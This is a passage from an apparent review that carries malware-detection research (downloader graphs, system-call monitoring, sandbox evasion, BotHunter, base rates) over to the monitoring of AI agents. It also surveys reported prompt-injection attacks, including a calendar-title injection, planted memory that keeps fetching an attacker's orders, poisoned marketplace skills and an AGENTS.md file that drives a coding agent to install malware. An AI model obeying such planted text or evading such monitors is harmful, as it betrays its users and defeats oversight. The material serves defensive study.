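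Kwon and colleagues labeled the downloaders mainly with VirusTotal, counting one as malicious if at least 30% of the antivirus engines flagged it. They added more labels from Symantec's own records and a US library of known software. Of about 900,000 downloaders, they labeled 67,609 as malicious and 87,906 as harmless, which left more than 80% unlabeled.

Two properties of the graphs, diameter and growth rate, are easy to interpret. The diameter is the greatest distance between any two files, counted in arrows along the shortest route. A downloader that fetches several payloads directly has a graph of diameter 2, and a diameter of 3 or more means that some payload went on to download something else. This happens because criminal gangs earn money for each installation and distribute one another's downloaders. Malicious graphs that lasted tended to grow slowly, which Kwon and colleagues attributed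 to attackers trying to avoid attention.

| Property of the influence graph | Share of graphs with this property that were malicious | Share of malicious graphs that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of 3 or more | 84% | Almost 12% |
| More than 1.5 days per new file, on average | Almost 88% | Over 65% |

Neither property was enough to identify malicious graphs. Long chains were a strong sign but rare, and about a third of the malicious graphs grew quickly. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a set of 40 decision trees that vote, on these and other properties. The most useful property was how many computers each file appeared on. A downloader found on many machines may look legitimate, but it is more suspicious if each machine receives a payload that hardly any other machine has.

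On a test set with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless graphs, the classifier caught 96.0% of the malicious ones at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Much of this success came from comparing data across computers. At a 3% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 98.7% with all the properties, but only 59.6% without those that used data from the whole population of machines. A company like Symantec has such data, but the owner of a single computer or a single agent does not.

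Harmless graphs are also far more common than malicious ones in practice, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Kwon and colleagues ran the classifier on a larger set of 43,668 malicious and about 1.39 million harmless graphs, where it caught 91.8% of the malicious ones at the same false-positive rate. That comes to about 40,000 correct alarms and 14,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in four was wrong. This result somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the larger set included graphs it had been trained on.

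A fairer test of future performance trained the classifier only on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2014. It caught 99.8% of malicious graphs with 1.9% false positives, without using the number of computers on which each file appeared. The test again had about as many malicious graphs as benign ones. Benign graphs are more common in real use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of detections there, but the classifier still worked on data from the year after its training data ended.

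### How much earlier

Speed matters because malicious downloaders often went unnoticed for a long time. Of the 67,609 in the study, 54% appeared on a customer's computer before anyone submitted them to VirusTotal, an average of 80.6 days earlier. In the summary *Detecting Malware With Downloader Graph Analytics*, Dumitraș, one of the researchers, describes this gap as the period before any of VirusTotal's antivirus products could detect them. But the study measured the time to first submission, and a product might have recognised a file before anyone submitted it.

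The graph method detected files an average of 9.24 days before their first submission, but this lead depends heavily on when the detection is considered to have happened. If the graph was enough to incriminate a file as soon as the file appeared, the lead would be 20.91 days. If the method had to wait until the last file joined the newest graph, it would be 23.73 days late. The 9.24 days come from a middle estimate, in which the method detected only 28% of files before their first submission, so the average reflects long leads on a minority of files. For files that at least 30% of engines eventually flagged, the middle estimate rises to 25.24 days.

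All of these results depend on antivirus engines for the labels. The 96% measures agreement with the engines' eventual labels, so a downloader that no engine ever recognised cannot count as a miss. Kwon and colleagues also tried the classifier on unlabelled graphs. About 78% of those it classified as malicious contained at least one file that some engine flagged, compared with 1.6% of those it classified as harmless. This is encouraging, but it still relies on the engines. The study also left out graphs with fewer than three files, so its results don't cover a downloader that fetches one payload and stops. A program that hides its activity from the operating system would not appear properly in the records.

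Kwon and colleagues considered a simpler remedy, asking the user to approve every program download, but rejected it because security updates work best when nobody has to click. They preferred to require any program that downloads others to carry a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that identifies the publisher. However, 22.4% of the malicious downloaders already had a valid signature, so the requirement would not have kept them out, though it might help investigators find their publishers.

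### Downloaders that act together

In *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2017), Kwon, Srinivas and colleagues searched the same collection of data for a different sign, downloaders that move between sites as a group. When a criminal network orders its downloaders to deliver something, many of them contact the same sites within a few days, and later they move together to new sites. Legitimate updaters also act in groups, but they keep returning to the same servers. The researchers searched 33.3 million downloads from 2013, on 1.9 million computers, for groups that repeatedly moved together, a method that needed no examples of known malware.

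It found 127,495 such groups. The paper reports over 92% true positives and fewer than 5% false positives, but these are shares of the groups found, not of all campaigns. Kwon and colleagues say they could not estimate how many campaigns were missed, since nobody has a complete list. They also used a generous standard, counting a group as a correct detection if a single downloader in it had delivered a single malicious or unwanted file. VirusTotal had reports on only about 17% of the files.

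The method flagged downloaders a median of 165 days before they were first submitted to VirusTotal. It flagged 1,182 before their first submission and 213 after. This lead is much longer than in the 2015 study, but it applies only to downloaders that took part in coordinated campaigns and were submitted during 2013. The groups also included a legitimate company's media player whose update system had delivered a trojan. The player itself was not malicious, so checking it at installation would not have revealed the trojan.

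### Whether the method carries over to agents

An inbox assistant is more like the browsers in these studies than the malicious downloaders, because its job is to fetch things. The three most popular browsers had downloaded 94.8% of the malicious downloaders in the 2015 data, though the browsers themselves aren't malware. Kwon and colleagues removed browsers from their harmless training examples because what a browser downloads is unpredictable, and they excluded browser downloads from the 2017 study. We would likewise learn little about an inbox assistant from a record of everything it has read.

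The more promising equivalent is to start from one email or one skill and record what the agent fetched and did because of it. This is harder than for programs, where the operating system can log which process downloaded which file. An agent's log shows that a tool call came after an email, but not whether the email caused it, because the model received all its text as one sequence. Attacks on agents can also happen faster. The influence graphs lasted 75 days on average, and slow growth over days was one of the best signs of malice, but an agent can read a hostile email and forward the mailbox in its next step.

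## What behavioural and network monitoring added to antivirus, and what it missed

A downloader's payload eventually has to change files, contact a server or send data out, and disguising the file does not hide those actions. Since the 1980s, researchers have built detectors that record what programs and users do rather than what files contain. How well they work depends heavily on which actions they record and how rare attacks are among the cases they classify.

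### Sequences of system calls

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file or send data, and each such request is a system call. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed learning which short sequences of calls a program normally makes and treating unfamiliar ones as a possible break-in. The idea came from the immune system, which can react to a germ it has not encountered before because the germ is not part of the body.

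The paper's small example uses a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit looks up how much of a resource the program may use.) The method slides a window of four calls along this sequence and records which calls come one, two and three places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
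|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose a later run differs only in its fourth call, which is open instead of mmap. Four of its pairs are missing from the table: the first open followed by the new open three places later, read followed by the new open two places later, and the new open followed by another open one place later and by getrlimit two places later. With a lookahead of k places, a run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%.

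Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers mail on Unix computers. They composed 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the table had only about 1,500 entries, and almost none were added after the first 3,000 calls. A program's code is fixed, so its calls tend to come in the same local order.

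With a window of 11 calls, successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. Two failed attacks had rates of 0.6% and 2.7%. A harmless mistake, two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop, produced a rate of 2.3%, higher than some of the successful attacks. The mismatch rate therefore indicated unusual behaviour, but not whether it was hostile. Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold for an alarm or measure false positives on a working mail server. Normal mail produced no mismatches, but only because they had kept adding mismatches to the table until none were left.

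They expected the method to miss any attack in which the program makes its usual calls, and any intruder who logs in with someone else's password. The method also leaves out the details of each call. The table records that sendmail opened a file, but not which file. Similarly, a list of an inbox assistant's tool calls might show that it sent an email, but not to whom.

### What programs change

Forrest and colleagues built a separate table for each program, but an antivirus product also has to judge programs it has no table for. Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues tested in *AccessMiner* (2010) whether call sequences could be used to judge such programs. They recorded more than 1.5 billion system calls from 242 applications on ten people's own computers, and added recordings of 10,838 malware samples. Their detector learned which sequences of three calls appeared in malware but never in harmless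 programs. They trained it on nine of the computers and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each computer.

Settings that caught most of the malware also flagged almost 40% of the harmless applications. All but two of the 242 applications produced at least one sequence that no other application did, and the most heavily used applications produced the most of these. An unfamiliar sequence usually meant that someone had installed a new program or used an old one in a new way.

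Lanzi and colleagues then ignored the order of calls and recorded which folders each program used on the disk and in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Harmless programs mostly write to their own folders and temporary ones, while malware often tampers with other programs or the system. The final version of their model, which checked only writes, caught 91% of the malware with no false alarms.

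The zero is less impressive because the researchers reached it by adjusting the model after seeing its false alarms. At first the model also checked what programs read and ran, and its disk part flagged almost 15% of harmless applications, while its registry part flagged 6.6%. The researchers then restricted the model to writing, which lowered the two rates to 4.4% and 3.4%, and added rules to permit what had caused the remaining false alarms, such as programs updating themselves. An eleventh computer might well have produced new false alarms. They had also excluded about 3,000 malware samples that never wrote anything or opened a network connection, which was reasonable because many of these had quit or crashed early. Still, even before these changes, the disk part's rate of almost 15% was well below 40%. What a program changed was much more informative for judging unknown programs than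 the order in which it made its calls.

Malware that is meant to survive a restart registers itself in one of the places that Windows checks for programs to launch. *Gatekeeper* (Wang et al., 2004) calls these places auto-start extensibility points and proposes monitoring them for spyware. The spyware removers of the time ran on request or at intervals, often long after the spyware had arrived. By then it had already collected private information, and its source was hard to establish. A monitor that detects the registration as it happens can link it to whatever the user was installing. *Gatekeeper* gives statistics on the registrations of 120 real spyware programs and presents the method as a complement to signatures.

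Many legitimate programs, including antivirus software, register themselves in the same places, so the signal needs support from other evidence. The signal also misses attacks that don't need to persist. Lanzi and colleagues imagine a program that leaves nothing behind and sends spam only until someone restarts the computer. An email that gets an assistant to forward the mailbox immediately would also leave no such trace, although instructions planted in the assistant's memory would.

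### Test runs in a sandbox

Analysts can test a program before it harms a customer's computer by running it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. A sandbox can reveal a downloader's payload if the server delivers one during the test. Several research groups have trained classifiers on sandbox recordings and reported that the classifiers catch about 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate.

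Attackers adapted to this as they had adapted to signatures. Much malware now checks for signs of a sandbox and holds back its harmful behaviour when it finds them. Estimates of the share of malware that evades sandboxes in some way range from 40% to 80%, according to *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

Malware also behaves differently from one computer to another for reasons unrelated to hiding. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied 7.6 million recordings of program behaviour that an antivirus company had collected from 5.4 million customers' computers in 2018. Between computers, the number of actions a program took varied six times as much for malware as for harmless software, and the number of files it created varied 15 times as much. The Ramnit worm, for example, creates many locks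 (markers that programs use to coordinate) when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable copy of Windows 7, because one of its attacks needs them. Elsewhere it skips that attack. Sandboxes often ran Windows 7, so an analyst could easily have written a rule that looked for the locks and missed the worm on most customers' computers.

Recording a program on several computers helps. File names taken from three computers covered 90% of a program's runs on average, and using more than four added little. Rules are usually based on a single run, which Avllazagaj and colleagues conclude is not enough to make them reliable.

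Kaya and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance by testing three published types of classifier on about a million recordings of 26,000 programs from the same collection.

| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Malware caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95%, in earlier studies |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | About 17% |
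| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | About 49% |

Better training methods raised the two lower figures only to 22% and 52%. Part of the drop occurs because the behavioural classifier on a customer's computer receives only the programs that earlier checks could not settle, which are harder than average to classify. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox tests for this alone, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%. Much of the rest comes from differences between sandboxes and real computers. For example, malware that detects a sandbox often stops early, so the classifiers had learned to treat very short recordings as malicious. On customers' computers the malware kept running, so the classifiers could not rely on this sign.

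Kaya and colleagues tested research classifiers, and their malware consisted entirely of samples that one company's product had failed to stop at the time, so these figures do not mean that antivirus products miss half of all malware. But the gap between 95% and 17% is a strong reason to distrust any monitor tested only in a laboratory.

### Linking weak signs on a network

Downloads and connections to unfamiliar servers happen all day on any large network, so each is only a weak sign of infection. *BotHunter* (Gu, Porras and colleagues, 2007) combines such signs. It monitors traffic between an organisation's computers and the internet, and tries to detect when one of those computers has become a bot, a machine that takes orders from an attacker through a command-and-control channel.

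BotHunter records five kinds of event for each computer inside the network. The two inbound events are a scan for weaknesses and an attack on one. The three outward signs are downloading a program, exchanging messages with what looks like a command server, and starting to scan other machines. The system reports an infection if it has evidence of an inbound attack and at least one outward sign, or of two different outward signs even without evidence of an attack. It doesn't require a strict order, because sensors miss events and infections vary. An inbound scan counts about a quarter as much as an outward sign, because every network is scanned constantly.

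Gu and colleagues left a set of vulnerable computers exposed to the internet for three weeks and recorded 2,019 infections. BotHunter reported 1,920 of them, or 95.1%. Most of the 99 misses were due to corrupted recordings. But the infections were rather alike. All came in through the same two network ports, and they produced only about 40 patterns of warnings.

The test on a university department's network was more realistic. In four months BotHunter's sensors raised 2,563,402 warnings, more than 20,000 a day, and the system turned them into 98 reports, less than one a day. Sixty of the reports came from mail server traffic that happened to resemble an infection. Gu and colleagues lacked the data to tell whether the rest were real infections and assumed that all 98 reports were false. Program downloads had caused 1,013 of the warnings, and nearly all of those would presumably have wasted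 an administrator's time if each had been sent as an alarm.

BotHunter also found what was almost certainly a real infection on the university's network in February 2007. It had recorded no inbound attack, but it had recorded a scan, then command traffic, then outward scanning, and the command server was already on two published lists of known command servers. A system that required evidence of the initial infection would have missed it. In general, the later stages of a staged attack can reveal it even if nobody noticed the beginning.

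The approach depends on knowing the stages of an attack. Gu and colleagues modelled the bots of their day. They expected attackers to change their methods if the system became popular, and they let users define new models. For an agent, someone would first have to work out which combinations of tool calls are suspicious.

### Following information through a program

BotHunter treats events as related if they involve the same computer within a limited time. Information-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, aims to establish the connection directly. It marks data from a chosen source, such as the network, and carries the marks along as the program copies and processes the data. If marked data controls a sensitive operation, the tracker raises an alarm.

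This works well for protecting legitimate programs. For example, the developer of a document viewer probably didn't intend a downloaded document to determine which command the computer runs, so an alarm probably indicates a real attack. Researchers then applied the same idea to malware. A bot acts on outside commands, so Stinson and colleagues looked for programs in which network data determined the details of important system calls.

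Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, showed in 2008 why the second use is much weaker. Unlike the document viewer, the bot is written by the attacker, who can make it pass information along in ways that the tracker doesn't follow. Defenders can make the tracking stricter, but it then flags more harmless programs. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary weather or stock-price program downloads data and chooses a file name according to the format. A strict tracker would treat this program as a remotely controlled bot because the downloaded data influenced which file it opened.

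The strictest rule assumes that anything a program has read may affect everything it writes afterwards. This rule misses no flow of information, but it makes every program that uses the network look suspicious. Detailed tracking then becomes pointless, because noting that the program read outside data would give the same answer. Cavallaro and colleagues argue this from constructed examples. They acknowledge that tracking had been quite successful against the malware of the time, but their argument concerns programs that attackers design to defeat it.

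An inbox assistant falls between the two cases. Its owner chose it and no attacker wrote it, but its model processes all its text as one sequence, and any part of that text may affect any later action. A tracker that marks everything the model produces after reading an email would have the same problem as the strictest rule, even with no hostile programmer involved.

### Why most alarms can be false

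Detection rates and false-positive rates do not tell an operator how many alarms will be real. That depends also on how common attacks are, as Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained in 2000. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, and the fallacy is to forget about it. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

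P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 10 of which are hostile, and a monitor detects 95% of hostile runs with a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it raises 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9 false ones. About 0.94% of its alarms (9.5/1,009.4) are therefore real.

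Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 10 hostile runs would still be right in fewer than 1 alarm in 100. Lowering the false-positive rate makes a much bigger difference:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

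Axelsson's example is a small office network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each producing ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are hostile. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Some of the detectors tested by then had rates ten to a thousand times higher. The best came close, including one that learned from sequences of system calls, though Axelsson doubted how far those results would generalise.

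The numbers of intrusions and records are Axelsson's estimates. He also had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

By this formula, the best of Kaya and colleagues' standard classifiers, with 49% detection at 1% false positives, would raise about 5 true alarms and 1,000 false ones on the 100,000 runs above. The classifier for downloader graphs had a similar false-positive rate, but only about a quarter of its alarms were false, mainly because about 3% of the graphs in that test were malicious, compared with 0.01% of the runs here.

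It also explains why combining signs is so effective. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates checks only the runs flagged by the first, and makes its errors independently. About 9 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so almost half the alarms would be real, while the detection rate would fall only from 95% to 90%. BotHunter uses the same principle by requiring two signs. In practice the gain will be smaller because errors are rarely independent. Whatever causes one monitor to flag a harmless run may cause another to flag it too.

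### How antivirus products combine the layers

The studies show behavioural detection being used with signatures, although the history is often told as one replacing the other. Forrest and colleagues suggested storing signatures of known intrusions alongside their tables of normal behaviour. BotHunter got most of its warnings from Snort, an open-source network detector that works largely by matching signatures. In VirusTotal's checks of agent skills, the language model works alongside the antivirus engines.

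Kaya and colleagues describe how current security products for personal and office computers work, based on public documentation from companies such as VMRay, Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky. When a file arrives, the product first compares it with blocklists and signatures. If nothing matches, a machine-learning classifier examines the file without running it. These checks are enough to classify most existing programs. The product lets a program run and monitors its behaviour only if the checks are inconclusive. It doesn't test the program in a sandbox first, because that would take too long for a user who has just clicked on an attachment.

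It makes sense to check signatures first because they are quick and precise, and they work before the program has done anything. Behavioural monitoring can catch programs that nobody has seen before, but it is slower and makes more mistakes, so it helps that the earlier layers have already dealt with the easy cases. The layers also help one another. When analysts identify a new family of malware that got past the file checks, they can write a signature for it so that the product can block it on arrival.

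BotHunter requires two signs, whereas any layer in a chain can block a program by itself. Each layer therefore adds both detections and false alarms. A behavioural layer with a 1% false-positive rate would be a nuisance to millions of customers, however good the signatures in front of it were.

Behavioural monitoring also cannot detect a malicious program until it runs, because it needs some behaviour to analyse. Kaya and colleagues therefore count the program as an infection from the moment it runs. The product can then quarantine the program and delete its files, but it cannot get back a password that the program has already sent.

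## Staged attacks reported against deployed agents

Most published attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers showing that a product can be compromised. Fewer reports describe attacks by real adversaries, and many of those come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. The useful questions about each attack are what inspecting the initial instructions would have revealed and what evidence eventually exposed it.

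### Seven stages

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages of a malware campaign each one went through. They adapted the stages from the kill chain, a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to divide a break-in into steps that a defender might interrupt. For the inbox assistant, the stages would look like this, with counts from adding up the paper's list of cases:

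| Stage | What happens | Cases, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The assistant reads hostile text, for example in an email | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer forbids | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which files, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in the mailbox or in saved memory and can come back later | 17 |
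| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, programs or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The assistant sends out data, moves money or runs harmful code | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 attacks went through more than five. Reconnaissance comes later than in ordinary break-ins, where the attacker studies the target first. In these attacks, the hostile text causes the model to collect information about the target from inside.

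A *Lawfare* article by Brodt and colleagues recounts a five-stage demonstration in which researchers put hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation. When a user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title. It later opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The initial instructions contained only a question about meetings, and the visible trace of the attack was a video call that nobody had requested.

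Attacks with four or more stages became more common over the period:

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

These add up to 22, which the list of cases supports. The paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one", and its introduction gives at least fifteen, which matches the count for the last period alone.

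The trend is harder to interpret. Brodt and colleagues picked prominent cases, most of them demonstrations. A researcher who wants attention in 2025 has to do more than repeat an attack from 2023, so demonstrations would probably grow more elaborate even if criminals did nothing new. The products also changed. Seven of the 21 latest cases involve coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords. The sample is good evidence that long attacks on real products are possible, but it can't show how common they are.

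The number of stages is also a poor measure of how spread out an attack is over time. An email that stays in the mailbox after the assistant has read it counts as persistent, because the assistant might retrieve it again, so a single email that steals data the first time it is read can count as four stages. The coding is also generous in places. For two attacks on office assistants from Microsoft and Google, it counts the application's automatic retrieval of the attacker's text as privilege escalation, though that sounds more like initial access.

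Going by the entry points Brodt and colleagues give, the hostile text in 28 of the 36 cases came from a source such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a code repository. A check of the initial instructions would usually have missed it. The other eight cases include a malicious tool server, a skill file and messages the attacker typed in directly.

The 17 persistent cases divide similarly. In six, the text got into the application's long-term memory, where a check at the start of each session could have found it. In nine, it stayed in emails, documents or messages and came back only when a request retrieved it, so a check at the start of each session would miss it. Of the remaining two attacks, one persisted in a code repository and the other within a single session.

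### Two attacks with a control channel

A downloader's operator can wait until after the infection to decide what to install. Only two of the 36 attacks gave the attacker that kind of control through the model's own prompts. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it return repeatedly to an outside page for new orders. In January 2026, researchers got a session of Microsoft's Copilot to keep fetching new instructions from their server. Even a perfect inspection of the initial text in either attack could have revealed only that it handed control to someone else.

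An instruction for an assistant to keep collecting orders from a stranger would still have been worth reporting, because few legitimate notes contain one. The ChatGPT attack also changed the saved memory, and both attacks produced repeated requests to an outside address. BotHunter looked for similar traffic between infected computers and their command servers. Such traffic is weaker evidence of an attack when an agent browses the web all day, because the agent has legitimate reasons to return to the same site.

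Other attackers in the survey got the agent to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control malware. Brodt and colleagues note that the model served only as the entry point, and the rest of the attack happened outside it. Such attacks are easier to defend against in one respect, because antivirus products and network monitors are built to detect this kind of malware once it is running, even if nobody noticed the text that started the attack.

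### Hostile instructions on the web

Scans of the web can give an operator a rough idea of how often an agent will come across hostile text, which surveys of demonstrations cannot. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 pages per million.

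Many of these were attempts to keep AI systems away from a site's content, expose automated visitors or promote a business, and most were not serious attacks on the reader's agent. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of them, and visitors' comments accounted for only 1.8%. The most common one was a request for random numbers. Counts of injections are a poor measure of crime, partly because site owners trying to annoy scrapers use the same mechanism as thieves trying to get into a mailbox.

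Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial models such as GPT did so in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model followed the instruction even after identifying it as an injection. Some of the low rates are misleading because long pages exceeded the smaller models' capacity, and they produced no usable answer. The models also had no tools to misuse, so the test measured whether they obeyed the text, not what an agent might have done next.

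The scan's evidence on how pages change is more directly relevant to staged attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in the pages' ordinary elements were gone. Some had been in job adverts or other listings that had since closed. Others may still have existed on sites that serve different content to automated browsers. Probably few of these changes were hostile, but a verdict on a page could go out of date within three months, and a page judged safe could just as easily become harmful.

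Injections look more stable when traced backwards. Of the October pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. This overstates how long injections usually last, since one that appeared in March and vanished in June could not be in the October scan. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that a site could show hostile text only to certain agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler that built their archive. Such a scan therefore undercounts attacks that depend on what the page contains when the agent opens it.

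Google scanned the same public archive and reached a similar view of who writes these instructions. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, advertising, requests for AI agents to stay away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious instructions looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, and the starting number was evidently small.

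Google's first searches mainly found research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases as attacks. An ingestion filter that relied on those phrases would also wrongly flag such material, and this would most affect people who read about security for their work.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described more worrying pages in March 2026, based on the company's own detections. Of the injection attempts it detected and classified by purpose, 28.6% were meant to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past automated content moderation. Unit 42 rated severity by what the attempt's author wanted, so a hidden instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

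The best example of an attack by a real adversary in that report is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Some of the text was added only after the server delivered the page, so a reviewer's verdict could depend on when it looked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker. Inspecting the page revealed the attempt, but inspecting a review system's initial instructions would not have. Nobody has published a record from the reviewer's side, such as a log of an ad checker approving the scam.

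Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts inside companies rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts Check Point observed. Check Point, which sells security products, treats long payloads as a sign of indirect injection because attacks through documents and agents tend to be longer. But length is only a proxy, and people also paste long texts into chatbots for ordinary reasons.

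By Axelsson's arithmetic, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 1% of prompts even if none were hostile, so the share of prompts flagged doesn't show how many attacks there were. The fivefold rise is harder to dismiss because a constant error rate would not produce it, but it could still reflect changes in how customers use AI or in the detector itself. If close to 1% of prompts really were hostile, a much larger share of a monitor's alarms would be real than in the example of 10 hostile runs in 100,000.

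### Poisoned skills

On the skill marketplace ClawHub, criminals have clearly moved beyond experiments. SC Media reported that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on offer in early 2026 and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Another company, Bitdefender, put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42.

One campaign seemed to account for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, so the percentages make attackers seem more numerous than they probably were. The other six skills made up 0.2% of the marketplace. A single group can greatly raise the malicious share by uploading copies, and removing its accounts can lower it just as fast. For an operator estimating the risk from the next skill, how easily anyone can publish is a better guide than either percentage.

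*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, outlines how the attackers worked. They registered as developers, uploaded large numbers of skills disguised as legitimate ones and used social engineering to get users to download something else. The security company Trend Micro confirmed that some skills delivered a known family of password stealers for Macs. As with the Yahoo Finance skill that VirusTotal examined, the skill file contained an invitation to download the payload, which was stored on another server.

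Inspection worked fairly well in this case. The initial instructions would not have revealed the password stealer, but the skill's files could show that they directed the user to download an outside program. Koi's researcher, helped by an OpenClaw assistant, found the skills by auditing the marketplace, without having to wait for victims' computers to behave strangely. An auditor with access to the whole marketplace could also see that hundreds of skills were connected, much as Symantec's data on millions of computers exposed downloaders that looked harmless individually. A user who reads a single skill before installing it cannot make that comparison.

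The campaign was partly an attack on people, since it relied on users to follow the download instructions. It is weaker evidence of whether an agent would have followed them unprompted, although an agent with permission to run commands may not need a person to carry out the last step.

### Instructions in project files

Programmers' tools also load configuration files that control what they do when someone opens a project. Google Cloud describes a malicious one that instructed the tool to download and run code from elsewhere. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days after it first appeared on VirusTotal. VirusTotal's language model for describing files flagged it because of the behaviour the configuration implied, and an analyst at Google's security firm Mandiant then confirmed it was malicious. Google linked the file to an attacker it was already tracking.

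This attack came from a real adversary, and evidence of it was in the text before anything ran. The case supports checking files for what they would cause a tool to do, but one success doesn't show how many similar files the same model missed or how many harmless ones it flagged.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team prepared a code repository with no obvious malicious content and had the coding agent Claude Code set it up. Routine setup steps led the agent to fetch and run harmful code from outside the repository, which gave the researchers control of the machine. A reviewer would have had a better chance of spotting the attack from the command that ran the fetched code, or from the new connection out of the developer's computer, than from the repository's contents. The demonstration shows only that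 one arrangement worked, and no criminal is known to have used the attack.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

The clearest report of an attack on a deployed agent is Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026. It describes a customer's coding agent that tried, in the middle of a session, to install a package known to be malicious. The company's monitoring product blocked the installation before any code ran. Investigators traced the instruction to install the package to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session.

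Coding agents read a file with that name at startup and treat it as standing instructions from the project's owner. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration, which could then allow malicious code to run or an attacker to steal the agent's login. Forever reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using the real package on an isolated machine for the Codex test.

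Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever points out that a website can save a file there without the user's approval, and it showed by experiment that the whole attack could work that way. This explanation is plausible, but Forever did not observe it on the customer's machine, so a company that stopped websites from saving such files might leave the actual route open.

Unlike most of the attacks in the survey, this one was contained entirely in the initial instructions. The agent loaded the whole file before its first step, so a check at the start of that session would have covered the order. As with planted memory, a single check at installation would have missed it, and a check repeated every session still has to cover whatever the agent loads from its current folder.

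The monitor detected the attack through a conventional signature match, because the package was on a list of known malware. According to *Forever*, the campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for roughly two years before researchers exposed it. The change to the agent's own configuration was a more general sign of attack, similar to the registrations that *Gatekeeper* watched for on Windows. A monitor could detect such a change even if no one had seen the package before, but it would also raise false alarms, because some legitimate setup work changes the same settings.

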